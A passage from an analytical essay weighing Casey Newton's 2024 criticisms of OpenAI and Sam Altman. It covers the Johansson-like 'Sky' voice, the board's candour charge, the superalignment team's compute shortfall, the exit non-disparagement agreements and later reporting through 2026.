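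No lawsuit or public settlement appears to have followed, so no court has ruled on the dispute. The harsher description was still in use in August 2026, when Keumars Afifi-Sabet's TechRadar opinion piece, *'When I heard the released demo, I was shocked'*, referred to OpenAI's "impersonation" of Johansson.

### Whether Newton changed his mind

Newton had his first obvious chance to revise the charge on the Hard Fork episode of 24 May, two days after The Washington Post published its findings. The episode description in The New York Times' *ScarJo vs. ChatGPT + Neuralink’s First Patient Opens Up* lists as further reading an article headlined "Scarlett Johansson Said No, but OpenAI’s Virtual Assistant Sounds Just Like Her". The headline repeats the refusal and the resemblance but does not allege that OpenAI sought the resemblance. The description does not indicate whether Newton accepted the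 casting evidence.

Newton's position is clearer from the autumn of 2024, when he retold the story on PJ Vogt's podcast, Search Engine. OpenAI "never said this is Scarlett Johansson," he said, "but they absolutely let everyone believe it." This is a weaker claim than the one in his column. It could be true even if the casting was innocent, as long as people heard a likeness and OpenAI was content to let them draw the wrong conclusion. Newton did not say he was withdrawing the earlier charge, and he did not mention the casting dates. When Vogt raised the possibility that OpenAI had found a soundalike and then obscured the truth, Newton agreed with Vogt's general criticism but did not address that point.

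The retelling also contains mistakes that make OpenAI look worse. Newton said that Altman had posted "her" a couple of days before the demo and so "primed everyone" to hear Johansson, but the post almost certainly came after the demo. He described the demo as the first time OpenAI had shown off the voice, although it had been in ChatGPT since September 2023. He also said that Johansson had refused a second time just before the launch. According to her own statement, which Newton had quoted correctly in May, she and Altman had not connected before OpenAI held the demo. Launching without waiting for her answer was discourteous, but much less brazen than launching right after a second refusal would have been.

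Even the weaker claim is somewhat overstated. Newton's own column reported that Murati told journalists the week of the demo that OpenAI did not intend Sky to sound like Johansson. So the company had denied the connection before Johansson spoke publicly, although Altman's post to his nearly three million followers encouraged people to make it.

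## What Newton concluded about OpenAI's leadership

In his Platformer column of 20 May, Newton wrote that "OpenAI hasn't been the same company since Sam Altman returned as its CEO." He had kept thinking so during a week in which OpenAI repeatedly had to stop, reverse course and apologise. His lead example was the Sky dispute. He added that two leading safety researchers had resigned, that OpenAI had dissolved the team they led, and that it had made departing employees promise never to criticise it. He concluded that the company had been telling "a story about winning at all costs" since Altman's return.

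### The board's charge in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research lab. A business later grew up under the nonprofit, whose board could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, but gave the public no examples. More than 95 per cent of the staff threatened to quit. Within five days Altman had his job back, and all but one of the directors who had fired him resigned. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, had voted to fire Altman and then said publicly that he regretted it.

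Newton was already asking that weekend, in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, whether the board had a point, though he also wrote that it had "effectively ended OpenAI as we know it." That was an early version of his claim six months later that the company had not been the same since, and he wrote it before anyone knew how the crisis would end.

By May 2024, Newton thought people had misread Altman's firing. Many had blamed it on worries about AI safety, and he believed safety work had lost standing at OpenAI as a result. The board's stated reason was that Altman lacked candour, a charge Newton now thought "worth revisiting in light of Johansson's experience with him." Axios' *Scarlett Johansson scandal puts OpenAI's Sam Altman back in the hot seat* (2024) reported that a growing number of critics were saying they finally understood what the board had been talking about.

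Candor means volunteering what others need to know as well as not lying to them, and Johansson's experience resembles the board's complaint in that respect. OpenAI did not mention Altman's approaches to her in its account of the casting until she made them public. But the board had complained about what Altman told the directors who oversaw him, and a company owes the public much less information about a failed negotiation with an actress. The resemblance was a good reason to re-examine the board's charge, which is all Newton asked for, though it was not much evidence that the charge was true.

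### Resignations, computing power and exit agreements

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May, the day after the demo. Newton wrote that Sutskever had not worked for OpenAI since the failed firing. Sutskever left without airing any grievance, but Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with him and quit the same week, explained his reasons on X. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members.

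OpenAI formed the superalignment team in July 2023 to research how to keep AI systems acting as their makers intend even when the systems are far more capable than people. It publicly pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be spent over the next four years. Newton cited this pledge but had no information on how much the team had received. The next day, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team. They said that the team had never come close to receiving 20 per cent, and that senior executives had routinely turned down its requests for extra chips.

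The wording of the pledge makes a breach hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have given the team very little by May 2024 without falling behind. But by disbanding the team in its first year, OpenAI ensured that the team would never receive the rest. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

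Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike with a joint statement. They thanked him, said the company needed to keep improving its safety work, and called for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop." Newton thought they had avoided Leike's criticism. That is mostly fair, though the statement did express a different view of safety research, that companies learn more from testing the models they are building than from theorising about future ones. Someone who believed this might sincerely want a smaller superalignment team, but would still have to account for the pledge.

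Newton suggested that Sutskever may have stayed silent because of OpenAI's exit agreements. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, had reported for Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them even to acknowledge that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was often likely to be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, confirmed that he had given up his equity to leave without signing.

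OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. This does not answer the main complaint, because a threat can keep people quiet even if no one carries it out. Altman accepted the blame in a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He said he was "genuinely embarrassed" and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." OpenAI said it would change the documents and release former employees from the harshest terms.

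Altman's denial of knowledge soon came into question. Days later, Gizmodo reported that he and other senior executives had signed the documents, leaked to Vox, that gave OpenAI its hold over former employees' equity. His signature makes him responsible but doesn't prove that he knew, since a chief executive may sign papers without reading every clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more serious accusation in a declaration filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Fortune (2025), he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew and how involved he was. Markov had seen the company from inside, but by then he worked for its competitor Anthropic.

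### Which kind of trust the voice dispute concerns

Newton ended his column by asking why OpenAI would bother with superalignment when there was winning to do, and why it would bother getting actresses' permission when its numbers were going up. The two questions link failings that do not always go together. Leaders can lose people's trust by saying untrue things, disregarding a refusal, or dropping their promises about safety. An executive could be ruthless without lying, or lie habitually and still fund the safety team.

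The voice dispute is most relevant to whether OpenAI's leaders respect a refusal, and even on that point the case against them is weaker than Newton made it. Asking someone again after eight months is ordinary persistence, and OpenAI seems to have cast the voice actor before Altman first asked Johansson. But Altman posted the title of her film while his second request was still open, which linked her to a product she had declined to voice.

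It is weaker evidence about truthfulness. In *Do Not Mess With Scarlett Johansson*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who writes a newsletter on AI, took Johansson's statement as clear proof that OpenAI had lied when it called the resemblance a coincidence. He wrote before The Washington Post published its report on the casting. That report largely supports OpenAI's account, and the main remaining criticism of the company is that it left out Altman's approaches to Johansson.

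Mowshowitz also connected the voice to safety commitments, citing an OpenAI post that Newton's column did not mention. The post, published on 29 March 2024, about six weeks before the demo, described Voice Engine, OpenAI's tool for generating synthetic voices. It said that any broad deployment of such technology should come with "a no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. Johansson would have been an obvious name for the list. OpenAI could reply that it was describing good practice rather than making a promise, and that it was thinking of customers who upload other people's voices, not of actors it had hired itself. Still, a company that took its own advice seriously would probably have checked Sky against her voice before the demo.

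### Disorder or intent

Newton conceded that fast-growing startups often go through some tumult. OpenAI was growing fast, and Fortune (2024) reported that hundreds of people, many from product, sales and marketing, had joined a company whose earlier employees came largely from AI research and safety. A company like that can contradict itself without anyone intending to deceive. Newton countered that OpenAI's founders had not meant it to be a typical startup. That is a reason to hold it to a higher standard, but it doesn't establish whether its failures came from disorder or intent.

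There is some evidence that OpenAI's handling of the voice was disorganized. Quartz, citing a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, said that few people at OpenAI, even among those working on GPT-4o, knew Altman was pursuing Johansson. He had reached her through her agent, Bryan Lourd, a personal friend. When Lourd confronted him after the demo about how similar Sky sounded to Johansson, Altman was surprised. If Jang was also right that Altman had little to do with the casting, the people who chose Sky may not have known about his offer to Johansson, and he may not have thought much about Sky when he made it.

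This excuses the staff better than it excuses Altman. He knew Johansson had refused, he had just asked her again, and he presumably knew what the demo would sound like. His surprise might mean that he had not noticed the resemblance, or only that he had not expected her to object. The reporter Nitasha Tiku, whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalled telling another executive, who was in charge of a demonstration in September 2023, that Sky sounded like Johansson. He told her it was not intentional. OpenAI therefore had eight months in which somebody could have raised the matter with Altman or Johansson.

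Disorder explains Newton's other examples much less well. Somebody had to draft the exit agreements and decide how to enforce them. In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave departing employees seven days to sign, and when one refused and sought a lawyer, it switched to warning him that he might be unable to sell his equity. Kahn's sources said that executives repeatedly refused the superalignment team's requests. They said that Bob McGrew, then the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and that Murati was among those who made the decisions. Most of the second half of Newton's column would still apply if OpenAI had never released the Sky voice.

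However, the dates of these examples are a problem for Newton's claim that OpenAI had changed since Altman's return. Altman first approached Johansson, and OpenAI first released Sky, two months before the board fired him. Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of computing power got worse after the firing, but one said that it had troubled the team from the start. If Altman was not candid with his directors before November 2023, as the board complained, his return cannot have caused his lack of candor. His return did change the board, which lost most of the people who had been willing to remove him. Newton's thesis is easier to defend if it is about this change in the board, and he moved towards that version in his next columns.

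### Newton's later columns

The next Platformer column on OpenAI promised reporting on "who knew what and when", which was by then an open question about both the voice and the exit agreements.

In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from discussing the risks of their employers' work. Newton responded in Platformer with *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, which discusses Altman's character much less than the May column does. He had watched Meta and Google hire idealistic people to build safeguards, lose interest as commercial pressure grew, and then break up the teams. He thought OpenAI was following the same course, and that the five days after Altman was fired had been the turning point. The board could have recommitted the company to caution, but most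 employees preferred a conventional startup, partly because their equity would be worth millions.

This explanation does not require anyone to have lied, and it gives the employees who demanded Altman's return a share of the responsibility for the company they got. Newton also criticized the whistleblowers, whose allegations he found thin. He noted only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was crucial, and pointed to an anonymous hotline for employees' concerns. Newton still thought employees should be able to speak openly about the risks they saw.

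On Search Engine that autumn, Newton told Vogt he was somewhat surprised that Altman had changed very little about how he led the company. He called the exit agreements extraordinary, because technology companies might pay a departing executive to stay silent but did not threaten ordinary employees' equity. He also traced OpenAI's haste to November 2022, saying Altman had released ChatGPT when he did because he feared Anthropic would release a chatbot first. Newton described this competitiveness as fundamental to the company, which fits poorly with his earlier suggestion that the trouble began with Altman's return. OpenAI did not make anyone available for the programme.

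Newton returned to the firing in 2025, in Platformer's *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI*. He was responding to an excerpt from *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman by the journalist Keach Hagey, which he said settled what the board had meant by "consistently candid." A long passage quoted by asator, in *Warum wurde Sam Altman 2024 gefeuert?*, lists the main allegations:

- Altman did not tell the board that OpenAI was about to release ChatGPT.
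- He said that a safety board shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved one.
- He did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval.
- He personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, an investment vehicle, and had not told the board.
- He lied to Sutskever in an effort to push out another director, Helen Toner, who had publicly criticised his leadership.

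Altman said he held the fund in his own name for tax reasons, as a temporary arrangement, though it lasted two years. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account, he also said he did not benefit from it. Toner had made several of these allegations herself in an interview in May 2024, nine days after Newton's column, including that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

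These are far better grounds for doubting Altman's candour than anything in the Sky dispute, because they concern statements he made, or should have made, to the people who supervised him. The item about India also looks like the incident Kokotajlo raised, so Newton may have dismissed that complaint too quickly. But Newton did not think Hagey's account vindicated the board. He wrote that the directors had overreached, explained themselves badly and failed to see that they were endangering the company.

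Newton next judged Altman after a live recording of Hard Fork in June 2025, when Altman and OpenAI's Brad Lightcap walked on stage early and challenged Newton and his co-host about The New York Times' copyright lawsuit. In Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, Newton took this as a sign that Altman now followed only his own rules, where he had once had to answer to a more independent board. An unexpected entrance is slight evidence for that, and Altman apologised the same night for taking "the joke" too far. Newton's disclosure that his boyfriend works at Anthropic goes back at least to that column, but does not appear in the column of May 2024.

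Newton sounded calmer in Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025), published in December on OpenAI's tenth birthday. He called Altman "a steady leader" who was assembling experienced deputies. He worried that OpenAI was increasingly settling internal arguments in favor of growth and engagement. His example was Sora, its app for AI-generated video, which Altman had acknowledged was partly meant to raise money for the company's enormous costs. Because Altman was open about that motive, the criticism concerns OpenAI's priorities and has little to do with his honesty.

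Altman's honesty came into question again in April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of him in The New Yorker. The subtitle of Newton's Platformer column that month, *OpenAI is getting weird again*, listed the investigation among several things "raising questions ahead of an IPO." Farrow and Marantz had obtained memos that Sutskever compiled before the firing, and private notes by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI executive who now runs Anthropic. According to Tech Brew, one of the memos began with a list of Altman's consistent patterns of behaviour, and the first item was "Lying." Farrow and Marantz wrote that neither set of documents contained a single decisive piece of evidence, and that the case rested on an accumulation of smaller deceptions.

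Altman said he did not remember some of the incidents and disputed others. *OpenAI #16*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi), also quotes the reporters' account of the inquiry that followed his return, which produced no written report. Altman said he believed every director who joined after his reinstatement had received an oral briefing on the inquiry. Someone with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie."

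In the investigation, four people who had worked on the superalignment team or closely with it said that the team received between 1 and 2 per cent of OpenAI's computing power. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. OpenAI disputed the researchers' belief that it was saving better hardware for work that made money. Altman told the reporters that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", but that OpenAI would still run safety projects.

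By itself, a share of 1 or 2 per cent would fit the loosest reading of the pledge, in which most of the computing power would arrive in the fourth year. But according to Farrow and Marantz, when Leike complained to Murati about the shortfall, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she did say that, at least one of the executives deciding on the team's requests did not expect to make up the difference later.
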